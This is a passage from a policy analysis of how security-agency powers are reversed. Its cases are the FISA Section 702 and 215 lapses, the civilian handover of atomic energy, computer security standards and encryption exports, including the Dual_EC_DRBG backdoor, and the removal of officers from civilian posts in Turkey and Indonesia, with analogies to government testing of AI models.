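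The House and Senate could not agree on a longer renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 until April 2029, in a bill that also prohibited the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate refused to take up the bill on 5 June by 52 votes to 47, and CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans were among the opponents. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that a short extension failed in the House six days later, when members were leaving for a recess. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

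The spying law expired largely because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that the announcement stopped the negotiations. Democrats in both chambers withdrew their support at the same time and for the same reason, a possibility that a model of independent votes leaves out. Here the common cause made renewal less likely, but a terrorist attack that spring would probably have saved the law.

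### What the lapse changed

The lapse may change very little for the first nine months. The 2008 law let existing court orders run until they expired, and the court had reportedly approved a new one-year order in March 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the date collection must stop. Companies still have to comply until then. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply, and that in 2008 the court enforced similar instructions after the 180-day law had expired.

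If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do this for 350,000 people. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to identify other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. So even if the power in the current law ends, an executive order could restore part of it.

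The debate before and after Section 702 lapsed shows how blame works. Cotton warned that even a few weeks without the power could have severe or fatal consequences. In November Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, the attorney general and the head of the CIA warned Congress that delay put lives at risk. But Clayton also testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. This testimony is weak evidence for either side. It does not show that the United States could manage without Section 702, because the agencies were still using it.

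The continuing orders also removed much of the pressure to renew. In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that legislators seemed in no hurry to act. A clause that protects the agencies from a sudden cut-off can make a lapse easier to accept, because politicians don't expect to be blamed for a change that hasn't happened yet.

Secrecy makes the evidence harder to judge. By the FBI's own count, its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, which suggests that internal controls have worked. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article by critics of the programme, describes press reports of an unpublished court ruling on filtering tools, which agencies had reportedly used to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as searches. If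 so, the official count is too low, and nobody outside the government knows by how much. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in September that the administration had missed the legal deadline for releasing a court opinion that might settle such questions.

By late November, Democratic leaders on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the power before the new Congress took office in January. One of them, Senator Mark Warner, thought this could succeed only as part of a larger bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the annual defence bill at the last stage of negotiations. If it were added, a legislator who wanted a warrant rule would have to accept the renewal or vote against the whole defence bill. That would largely cancel the advantage of a sunset clause, because legislators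 could no longer let the power expire by doing nothing.

### Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the 2001 attacks, let the government obtain business records for intelligence investigations. In 2013 the press revealed that the NSA had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The power lapsed for one day in 2015 before Congress restored it with new limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* recounts.

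Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had just passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, but the two chambers did not agree in time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined other groups and four senators in asking the Senate for a proper debate and a chance to amend the bill (EFF 2020). When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it left Section 215 expired.

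This is better evidence that a sunset clause can end a power. The Department of Justice confirmed in a letter that the FBI had not used the expired provisions in foreign intelligence investigations begun after the lapse, or relied on the president's own powers instead. The FBI had used an exception for investigations already under way, in what the department called "a limited number of circumstances". Intelligence investigations can last for years, so the old power fades only as those cases close. The public also has to trust the department's account of how often the FBI uses the exception.

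The FBI had other ways to get some of the same information. PBS's *With or Without the Patriot Act*, written about the 2015 lapse, notes that the bureau could still send National Security Letters, which demand customer information from telephone and internet companies without a judge's approval. The bureau had issued more than 300,000 of these letters in ten years. A government can give up one power fairly easily if it keeps another that serves much the same purpose.

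Section 215 was also easier to give up because its best-known use had produced little. In February 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that the more limited telephone-records programme that followed the 2015 reforms had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA had already closed the programme. By contrast, officials say that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. That figure measures how often analysts use the material, not how much they would miss without it, but it supports renewal much more strongly than the results of the telephone-records programme did. The board's report also weakened the effect of secrecy by showing outsiders how little the telephone-records programme had achieved.

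### Sunset clauses beyond surveillance

From 1976, many American states tried end dates on a much larger scale, passing laws that would abolish whole agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey, *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience*, found that 36 states had adopted such laws and that about a third had since repealed or suspended them. Reviewing the agencies took a great deal of legislators' time. Most of the agencies were licensing boards and similar bodies with few secrets, so end dates may work even less well on intelligence agencies.

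Emily Berman, a law professor, examined security powers more directly in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013). She argued that end dates had seldom made Congress seriously reconsider these powers, partly because the executive controlled the information legislators needed. She proposed requiring the executive to supply that information before a renewal vote. Neither work gives a general rate at which sunset clauses end security powers, and there appears to be no reliable estimate.

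## Three American technologies that moved to civilian control

Somebody has to run a uranium plant or maintain an encryption standard, so a sunset clause, which ends a power without giving it to anyone else, would not work for them. When American politicians wanted security agencies to have less control over such things, they moved the work to a civilian body. Congress did this with atomic energy in 1946 and with computer security standards in 1987. President Clinton did it with commercial encryption in 1996, when he took it off the State Department's list of weapons. Each civilian body got the legal authority, but only the one for atomic energy also got the staff and equipment to use it.

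### Atomic energy

The Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that had built the atomic bomb, still ran the laboratories, reactors and uranium plants when the Second World War ended. War Department lawyers drafted much of the May-Johnson bill, the first plan for replacing it. The bill proposed a part-time commission and allowed military officers to hold its senior posts. President Truman asked Congress in October 1945 to pass the bill quickly.

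According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, General Leslie Groves, who had led the Army project, defended the commission's sweeping powers before the House of Representatives. Some leading physicists found the bill acceptable, including Robert Oppenheimer, despite his misgivings. But many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories complained about it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists became political activists in this debate. They feared that military oversight would harm future research.

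Support for the bill weakened, and Truman abandoned it. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute, which at first excluded the military from the new commission. Groves objected to its weak security rules and to the small military presence, according to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full time, because he thought more eminent people would serve part time. The Nuclear Museum credits him with persuading Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board. The House wanted a military representative on the commission itself, but Time magazine reported that it backed down after the senators refused. The commission therefore had to consult the military, but the military had no vote on it.

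Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. The Act created a commission of five members, whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission became the sole owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. The Act also directed the president to transfer the government's atomic weapons, plants, patents, contracts and technical records to the commission, along with any other Manhattan District property he chose.

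The commission took over on 1 January 1947. Alice Buck's official *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983) lists about 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 government workers and 38,000 contractor employees who transferred with the property. Most of them kept doing the same job for a new employer or a new client. New staff needed an FBI background check, but the Act let the commission employ people from the Manhattan District while their checks were pending. The commission therefore never had to rely on newcomers to run its reactors.

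### What the armed forces and the FBI kept

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the armed forces a Military Liaison Committee, chosen by the secretaries of war and the navy. The Atomic Energy Commission had to consult the committee and keep it "fully informed" on every matter the committee considered relevant to military uses. If the committee disliked a decision, it could complain to the two secretaries, and either of them could take the matter to the president. The Defense Department has a similar right of appeal over chip exports today, but it must win votes along the way, whereas the committee needed only one secretary's agreement to reach the president.

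The armed forces also had a post inside the commission, since the director of its Division of Military Application had to be one of their members. Whoever took the job remained an officer and kept his military pay, and the commission paid the difference between that and a director's salary. Congress had written this secondment into law, but the commission chose the officer.

The Act gave civilians control of making nuclear weapons and let the president order the commission to deliver them to the armed forces. Truman rejected the military's request for custody of the bombs in 1948, but from 1951 he and his successors gradually handed over finished weapons until the armed forces held almost the whole stockpile. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the Act also didn't say who could order a nuclear attack, so Congress left that decision to the president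 too.

Civilian control did not make the work more open. The Act created "restricted data", which covered all information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who disclosed such data to harm the United States could face the death penalty. McMahon's bill of December 1945 had promised the free dissemination of basic scientific information, but Congress dropped that section before the final vote, according to a history from Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

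The same secrecy rules required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the commission hired and of every contractor's employee who would see restricted data. The FBI also investigated all violations of the Act. Congress had thus removed one security agency from control and given another a new role. In 1952 Congress moved most of the routine checks from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission.

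The Army lost control of atomic energy but kept a right to be consulted, which is the result on the first test of reversal, legal authority. The transfer narrowly failed the staff test because of the reserved post and the liaison committee, and it failed the information test by design. It clearly passed the fourth test because the commission had the people and plants to do the work alone.

Failing the third test did little harm here because the armed forces were going to carry the bombs and needed to know how many there were and how they worked. A stronger criticism is that the liaison committee decided for itself which matters were military. The committee also outlasted the commission, which Congress abolished in 1974, dividing its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which a Defense Department official chairs, replaced the committee in 1986.

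### Computer security standards

The NSA acquired its role in civilian computer security in September 1984, when President Reagan signed the directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145). The directive argued that foreign spies could learn secrets by collecting large amounts of unclassified information, so the government had to protect "sensitive" unclassified data too. It made the NSA director the "national manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with authority to "review and approve all standards" in the field.

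The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian part of the Commerce Department, had been writing computer security standards for federal agencies. Under the directive, it could issue only those that a steering group approved. The president's national security adviser chaired the group, which included the defense secretary and the director of central intelligence but nobody from Commerce. Commerce had a vote on a lower committee that wrote detailed policies, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each had one too. A Defense Department official chaired that committee, and the NSA supplied its permanent staff.

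Under the directive, the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without the approval of that department's head, and it could only advise and assist private companies. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), GAO called the directive a positive step towards a policy framework. The case for it was much like the present case for letting the NSA test AI models, since no civilian agency knew as much as the NSA about breaking into computers.

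The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) then went much further, covering information whose loss could harm government interests well outside national security, including economic and agricultural data. Officials had also visited companies that sold access to databases and asked about their foreign customers. Librarians, database companies and members of Congress protested. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987, but by then Congress was considering a bill to take civilian standards away from the NSA.

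GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony on that bill, observed that the 1984 directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The directive and the bill both aimed to make federal computers safer, and they differed mainly on who should be in charge. Congress passed the bill, and Reagan signed it in January 1988. It made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST later that year, responsible for standards on federal computers that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The NSA kept responsibility for computers used for intelligence, military command and classified work.

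The Act told NIST to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate, and it reserved at least one seat for the NSA on a new advisory board. On paper, the NSA had gone from making the final decision to giving advice. In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush brought White House policy into line with the Act by issuing NSD-42, which limited the NSA director's job as national manager to national security systems.

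### The 1989 memorandum

By then the two agencies had changed the balance themselves by signing a memorandum of understanding in March 1989. It set up a working group of three people from each agency, which reviewed security techniques for civilian computers before NIST made them public, to check that they were consistent with national security. If the six could not agree, either agency could refer the dispute to the commerce and defense secretaries, and then to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was settled.

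Suppose NIST wanted to publish a strong new encryption method, and the NSA's three members objected because foreign governments would use it too. NIST's three members could not outvote them, so the standard would wait until a cabinet secretary or the president took up the matter, which might never happen for a technical document. The NSA could therefore delay standards indefinitely, although it no longer had the power to approve or reject them that it had held under the 1984 directive. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that the memorandum gave the NSA more authority than Congress had intended in the Act.

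NIST had little choice but to cooperate with the NSA. In *Privacy on the Line*, a history of wiretapping and encryption, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau compare the two agencies' programmes for unclassified computer security in the late 1980s. The NSA's had about 300 people and $40 million, while NIST's had 16 people and $1.1 million. Congress had transferred the responsibility to NIST, but not the staff. When NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures in 1991, the algorithm came from the NSA.

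In 1997 NIST turned to another source of expertise, inviting cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs for a new encryption standard. Fifteen designs entered the competition, and the entrants spent much of the next three years publicly looking for flaws in one another's designs. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA advised NIST during the competition, but outsiders could check its advice against everyone else's.

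### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST did not handle every standard this way. In 2006 it published four methods for generating random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had developed. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but with large numbers nobody knows a practical way to work backwards and find the multiplier. The standard specified two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator kept a secret number *s*. In each round it did the following:

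1. It calculated the point *sQ* and took its horizontal coordinate, a number 256 bits long.
2. It discarded 16 of those bits and gave out the other 240 as random output.
3. It calculated *sP* and used that point's horizontal coordinate as the new secret number.

This is safe if *P* and *Q* are unrelated. But suppose the person who chose them first picked a secret number *e* and set *P* = *eQ*. That person sees 240 bits of output and tries every possible value of the missing 16, which is only 65,536 guesses. One of them gives the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *e* gives

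*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*,

and this reveals the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which guess was right, and from then on the attacker can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody else can do this without *e*, or tell from the two points whether anyone knows it.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility at a conference in August 2007, without accusing the NSA of keeping such a number. The standard let users generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the published ones. The generator was also far slower than the alternatives, so companies had little reason to choose it. NIST nevertheless left it in the standard for another six years.

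In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST advised people that month to stop using the generator. In December Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the generator the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after the 2007 warning, but he did not admit to a back door.

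The suspicion remains unproven because no one has published the number *e*, but the design, its origin and the leaked documents strongly support it. The design was dangerous regardless of who chose the points. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with one of their own.

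NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review how it developed cryptographic standards. In July 2014, the panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and work more openly. The panel accepted that NIST would keep consulting the NSA, but thought NIST must be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it.

NIST already had the legal right to reject the generator in 2006, so the Computer Security Act had formally reversed the agencies' roles. Few NSA staff took part in NIST's daily work, apart from the joint working group. But the NSA saw techniques before the public did, and for years NIST could not judge the NSA's mathematics well enough to reject it. NIST passed the fourth test in the encryption competition, where it let outsiders do much of the checking. NIST's governing statute still requires it to consult the NSA, among other agencies.

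### Encryption exports

Until 1996 the State Department licensed most exports of strong encryption as munitions, and the NSA reviewed the technology. A company selling secure email software to a foreign bank had to go through the same licensing system as an arms manufacturer. On 15 November 1996 President Clinton directed officials to move commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. In his memorandum, he cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. Products designed for military use stayed on the munitions list.

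The State Department is also a civilian body, so this transfer changed how the government classified the technology more than it changed who had influence. The accompanying order, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Executive Order 13026, 1996), added a law-enforcement agency, the Justice Department, by giving it the right to review licence applications for these products and a vote on the appeal bodies. The department includes the FBI, which wanted to be able to read criminals' messages.

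The order also weakened one of the exporters' best arguments, that foreign buyers could get similar products elsewhere. Export law normally required officials to consider this. Clinton declared that encryption exports could do harm even when similar products were available abroad, and that officials could not discuss the facts about this in public or in court without revealing secrets. The commerce secretary could still consider foreign availability, but did not have to.

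Clinton's memorandum provided for a return to the old system. If Congress passed a new export-control law, the secretaries of defense and state and the attorney general would have to judge whether it allowed adequate controls on encryption. If they decided it did not, the products would go back to the munitions list where the law permitted. Congress passed such a law in 2018, but Commerce still licenses commercial encryption.

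The controls did not become much looser at first. The rule that carried out the transfer (Federal Register, 1996) imposed new controls for national security and foreign policy reasons. It also referred to a government plan for a worldwide key management system, in which officials hoped companies would keep spare keys that the police could obtain with legal authority. Few customers wanted this, and foreign companies could sell them software without it. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on encryption source code violated the right to free speech, though the full court later agreed to rehear the case.

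The major change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to private buyers in nearly every country after a technical review. That October the bureau, now called BIS, removed a 30-day waiting period for the European Union and eight other countries. In 2010 it dropped the wait for less sensitive products and asked for an annual report instead.

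### What exporters still send to the NSA

Exporters had to send the reports both to BIS and to the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The regulations do not name the NSA, but Crowell & Moring's *Welcome Revisions to the Encryption Export Control Regulations* identifies the coordinator as the NSA's, and Thompson Hine's *Encryption Exports Annual Self-Classification Reports Due February 1, 2021* gives an NSA address.

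BIS abolished several of these notices in March 2021. *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that exporters no longer have to report most mass-market products they classify themselves, or send an email about test versions of software. According to BIS's *Encryption items*, programmers who publish encryption source code must notify the two agencies only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that are secret or that no recognised standards body has adopted.

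The remaining duties appear mainly in BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. This regulation states that the coordinator will review all classification requests and reports that exporters submit under it.

| What the exporter sends | When |
|---|---|
| A request to classify a more sensitive product, with technical details | Usually 30 days before export |
| A list of less sensitive products that the exporter has classified itself | By 1 February each year |
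| A report on sales of certain sensitive products, with buyers' names and addresses | By 1 February and 1 August |
| Notice that a product already classified now uses longer keys | Before export |
| The location or a copy of public source code with non-standard cryptography | On publication, and again if the location changes |

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*, as in force in August 2026, still required companies to send the annual list to Fort Meade. According to BIS's *Annual self-classification*, even a company with nothing new to report must send an email saying so, unless it exported no such products that year.

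The sales reports reveal the most. They cover, for example, equipment that encrypts long-distance network traffic at 250 megabits per second or more. Links between large data centres run much faster, so the NSA may already be learning who buys some of the equipment for AI data centres abroad.

If BIS has not objected to a complete classification request within 30 days, the exporter can normally go ahead with the export. BIS can pause the 30-day period to ask for more information, but an NSA reviewer's failure to act does not block the sale.

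The 1996 transfer did little by the tests of reversal. It ended the State Department's authority over commercial products but gave another department a vote. No NSA officers had to leave, because the reviewers worked at Fort Meade. They still receive information 30 years later, though less since 2021, and it is unclear whether BIS could judge an unfamiliar encryption method without them. Exporters gained far more in 2000, when the government relaxed the rules by withdrawing measures but left the NSA's role in place.

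### Why the results differed

The table compares how the three transfers did on each test.

| Test | Atomic energy | Computer security standards | Encryption exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority ended | Yes, except for consultation | Yes, for civilian systems | For the State Department; Justice gained a vote |
| Staff left | No, an officer ran one division | Mostly, apart from the joint working group | No staff to withdraw |
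| Access to information ended | No | No | No, but it narrowed in 2021 |
| Civilian body could work alone | Yes, from 1947 | Not at first | Unclear |

No transfer passed the third test, partly because the security agencies had a legitimate interest in each technology and partly because the civilian side gave up little at the time by allowing them access. Truman and Congress could tell the public that civilians controlled atomic energy while generals still read the commission's papers. Demanding that the generals stop reading them would probably have lost the bill votes.

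The politics behind the transfers help explain the other results. In 1945 the scientists who wanted civilian control were also the people the new commission needed to employ, so their campaign produced both a law and a workforce. Opponents of the 1984 directive mainly wanted to stop the NSA from interfering with civilian information. Congress satisfied them by changing who was in charge, but paid less attention to whether NIST had enough cryptographers. Software companies in the 1990s wanted to sell more products abroad. Once they could, they had little reason to spend money on removing the NSA as a recipient of their reports.

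The three cases also differed in how long the security agency had worked on the technology before the move to civilian control. The Army had run the atomic project for less than five years when it handed everything over at once. The NSA had decades of experience in cryptography before Congress acted, and path dependence would predict that such an advantage is hard to overcome. NIST began to catch up only when there were enough academic cryptographers to offer an alternative to the NSA.

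### How AI compute differs

The government owned nearly everything in the atomic project, so the president could transfer it with an order. Private companies own most AI chips, data centres and frontier models. Congress could move the NSA's testing role to CAISI, but it could not give CAISI a working industry, which the Atomic Energy Commission did receive. It could transfer the government's part of the work, such as the classified benchmark, the scores of earlier models and the contracts for secure computers. The 1946 Act listed the equivalent items in detail, and a law on AI testing could do the same.

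Private ownership also helps the civilian side, because much of the expertise in AI is in companies and universities. In 1987, by contrast, the NSA knew more about codes than anyone outside government. CAISI could consult outside experts publicly, as NIST did for its encryption standard, and rely less on the NSA. But many of these experts work for the companies whose models need testing, so CAISI would also need enough staff of its own to notice when their advice was self-interested.

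A slow transfer would do much more harm with AI because the technology changes faster. A uranium plant worked in much the same way the day after the commission took it over, and the encryption standard NIST chose in 2000 is still in use, but AI developers release new models every few months. Two and a half years passed between the signing of the Computer Security Act and the directive that confined the NSA's formal role to national security systems. A similar delay today would leave several generations of models with no agency clearly responsible for testing them. Files handed to a civilian body would also go out of date sooner, so it would need the people who write new tests as well.

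The same speed could help a government that wants to end an agency's access. Companies' 2001 reports on their encryption products may still describe equipment in use, but the NSA's files on AI models would soon lose most of their importance if new information stopped arriving.

AI compute most resembles encryption in its commercial market. Like software companies in the 1990s, American chip companies want foreign customers and complain that controls help their competitors. But anyone with the right training could write encryption software and distribute it over the internet, which made the controls look pointless. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and a buyer who cannot get them has fewer good alternatives. Commercial pressure may therefore take longer to loosen chip controls than it did encryption controls.

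Even if the pressure succeeds, it may not change the security agencies' roles. A chipmaker benefits when the government approves its sale, regardless of which departments vote on the next one. Encryption exporters were similarly uninterested in who read their reports, and BIS did not abolish even the notices about ordinary public source code until 2021.

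## Removing officers from civilian institutions

In the United States, responsibility for atomic energy, computer security and encryption exports moved from one agency to another. Turkey, Indonesia and the BBC instead kept their civilian institutions and tried to remove the security services from them. Turkey's parliament removed generals' posts while the country was trying to join the European Union, and Indonesia's army gave up its seats after a dictator fell. The BBC ended most of MI5's checks on its staff after a newspaper exposed them. Indonesia is the best test of whether these reforms last, because its parliament partly reversed them in 2025.

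### Turkey's reserved posts

Schaefer's *First Civilian as Head of National Security Council* notes that Turkey's armed forces had overthrown the government three times by 1980. Between coups, they monitored elected politicians through the National Security Council, where military commanders sat with the president and senior ministers. Oxford Business Group's *Eyes on Military After EU Reforms* traces the Council to the 1960 coup and its later form to the 1980 coup. A general ran the Council's secretariat, which could demand documents, including secret ones, from any ministry.

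In June 2003 General Tuncer Kılınç, then head of the secretariat of Turkey's National Security Council, wrote a letter warning against the sixth package of reforms tied to EU membership. CSIS, an American think tank, notes that the government sent the package to parliament anyway. The government held 366 of the 550 seats. By late July the army's leaders had dropped their objection to a civilian head of the secretariat, according to RFE/RL (2003), and on 30 July parliament passed the seventh package.

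This law made the Council an advisory body and opened the post of secretary-general to civilians, according to the Washington Institute. It also repealed the secretariat's right to documents. A cable from the US Embassy in Ankara, *Turkish Parliament Passes NSC Reform Package* (2003), called the changes "limited in scope" but a positive step towards elected civilian authority. The commanders kept their seats on the Council, and another general ran the secretariat for a year. The first civilian secretary-general, Mehmet Yiğit Alpoğan, a former ambassador to Greece, took over on 1 October 2004, 14 months after the vote, according to *Democratization, civilianization in Turkey spearheaded by AK Party governments* (2018), an article in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah.

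According to the news digest OODA Loop, a 2004 constitutional amendment cut the posts reserved for the military in several institutions, including a seat on the Higher Education Council, which supervises universities. Bianet's *Military Steps Back, Yet Media Bans Contiue* reports that a separate law ended the National Security Council's right to propose a member of the broadcasting board, which shrank from nine members to eight. The National Security Council had gained that right only in 2002, through a law that Reporters Without Borders called "seriously repressive" in Bianet's *RSF deplores repressive amendments to media*. The seat was only about two years old, and little yet depended on it.

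A less famous rule change affected far more bodies by removing police officers and gendarmes, who police the countryside, from the local boards that investigate human rights complaints. The US Embassy in Ankara (2004) counted 930 boards, 81 in provinces and 849 in smaller districts. Under the new rules, governors or their deputies, whom the central government appoints, chaired the board meetings.

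These reforms had a deadline because EU leaders had promised in December 2002 to decide two years later whether Turkey met the political conditions for membership talks. All of the changes came within those two years. Oxford Business Group says broad public support for membership gave the government a sound political basis. The governing AK Party also had its own reasons to weaken the generals. In 1997 the generals had used the Council to force out a government led by the Welfare Party, to which several of the AK Party's founders had belonged.

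The party's own interest probably explains why the reform lasted after the hope of EU membership was gone. Membership talks began in October 2005, and the EU froze parts of them a year later. The EU now has little to offer Turkey in exchange for keeping generals out of the secretariat, but no general has returned to run it.

### Where the generals' power went

The army could still influence politics without the posts. In April 2007 the General Staff published a warning on its website about the coming presidential election. The government responded by calling an early general election, which it won.

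The secretariat remained hard for outsiders to examine under its civilian head. A critic named Cetin complains in Bianet's *Civilian MGK Still Non-Existent* that the secretariat's old regulation was secret and that nobody had seen the promised replacement. Civilians also needed to learn the work. Cizre discusses a "knowledge asymmetry" in a study of Turkey's security sector and lists building civilian capacity among the challenges for reform.

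When the generals lost power in 2003, the main beneficiary was the prime minister, who gained the right to propose the Council's secretary-general. Some people say the generals' power simply passed to the intelligence service and the presidency, but the National Intelligence Organisation gained more power through separate laws a decade later. A 2014 law let it demand information from public bodies, banks and companies, much as the Council's secretariat had been able to do with ministries. In August 2017, a year after a failed military coup, an emergency decree moved the service from the prime minister's control to the president's.

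The presidency's gain is clearest in the universities. The Higher Education Council lost its military seat in 2004 and later lost much of its own power. In 2018 a decree removed the council from the appointment of university rectors and left the choice to the president. The Constitutional Court later ruled against this, according to Duvar English's *Top court rules Turkish president’s appointment of university rectors unconstitutional*.

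Aknur (2013), in *Civil-Military Relations During the AK Party Era*, had already concluded that civilian control had advanced without producing a genuinely democratic model. Bayramoglu (2022), in *The Military*, describes a new model of civil-military relations after the 2016 coup attempt. Power did move to the presidency and the intelligence service, but the reforms of 2003 and 2004 did not require this. They removed military officers from civilian bodies but did not limit the powers that another security institution might later receive.

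### Indonesia's dual function

Under President Suharto, Indonesia's armed forces had an official "dual function" in defence and government. Serving and retired officers held key posts at every level, from the national cabinet to district administration, as *Political Reform in Indonesia after Soeharto* (2010) describes. In the early 1970s, about 80 per cent of provincial governors had a military background.

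An economic crisis and mass protests forced Suharto from office in May 1998. The army's leaders gave up some of its political roles before civilians could take them away. *Civil-Military Relations in Post-Suharto Indonesia* reports that they planned to greatly reduce *kekaryaan*, the practice of appointing officers to civilian posts. Officers already in such posts had to choose between retiring from the army and returning to it. The army also stopped supporting Suharto's party, Golkar. The number of officers with reserved seats in the House of Representatives fell from 75 in 1998 to 38 in 1999, according to IndraStra's *Purnawirawan-based Military Reform and Party Development in Indonesia* (2017). The last of these officers left the House in 2004.

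A law passed that October allowed serving officers to work in only ten civilian institutions, most of them concerned with security, and required them to resign or retire before taking any other civilian post. The rule was easy to apply because an officer's employment status is a matter of record. By 2010 fewer than 10 per cent of governors were retired officers, and in 2014 retired officers won only 16 of the 560 seats in the House.

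Critics doubted from the start that the reform went deep enough. Mietzner (2006) records a heated debate in which human rights groups and some academics called the changes largely superficial. One weakness was that the army kept its network of regional commands throughout the country. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's Democratic Transition and Stalled Military Reform* argues that civilian leaders had little incentive to dismantle the network because it helped them carry out policy outside the capital.

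Indonesia's defence ministry was another weakness. From 1999 to 2014 its ministers were civilian politicians, but serving officers often held most of the posts under them, according to *Democracy and Military Oversight in Crisis*. President Joko Widodo gave the ministry to a retired general in 2014 and to another, Prabowo Subianto, in 2019. Prabowo negotiated arms purchases with foreign governments without first getting the usual approvals. Fifteen years under civilian ministers had not given the ministry a civilian staff that could make him follow the procedure.

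### The longer list of 2025

Prabowo became president of Indonesia in October 2024. In early 2025, Lieutenant Colonel Teddy Indra Wijaya was his cabinet secretary and Major General Novi Helmy ran the state food agency, Bulog. The Jakarta Post's *TNI Law revision a wasted chance to boost military professionalism* (2025) names both as serving officers in strategic civilian posts. The government had therefore exceeded the 2004 limits on such appointments before parliament changed them.

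BenarNews' *Amid pro-democracy protests, Indonesia allows more military officers in civilian posts* reports that legislators rushed the revision through after closed-door discussions. A House commission approved it on 18 March 2025, and the full House passed it two days later, according to The Diplomat (2025). All eight parties voted in favour, according to ABC News' *Why Indonesia's new military law is alarming pro-democracy activists and rights groups*. Protesters in Jakarta opposed the revision, but the president's coalition controlled most of the House.

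Serving officers in Indonesia can now work in 14 institutions instead of ten. JURIST's *Indonesia expands military role in civilian affairs amid protests* (2025) lists five additions: the Attorney General's Office and the agencies for borders, disasters, counterterrorism and maritime security. The total rose by only four because the new law counts the defence ministry and the national defence council as one entry. Merged entries also partly explain an apparent concession during drafting, when the list shrank from 16 entries to 14. Ayu's *TNI Law revision* (2025) reports that the law minister gave this explanation.

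Parliament also widened an existing exception. The 2004 list included the state's cryptography agency, while the text of the new law, the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 3 Tahun 2025* (2025), refers to "cyber and/or" cryptography, a much larger field. Another article gives the army the added task of helping to counter cyber threats.

Under the new law, the head of a civilian institution must request any officer who serves there, but the commander of the armed forces manages the officer's career in coordination with that institution. The officer is therefore on secondment and has good reason to keep the armed forces satisfied. The law also raises retirement ages, up to 63 for four-star generals, which could increase the number of senior officers looking for posts.

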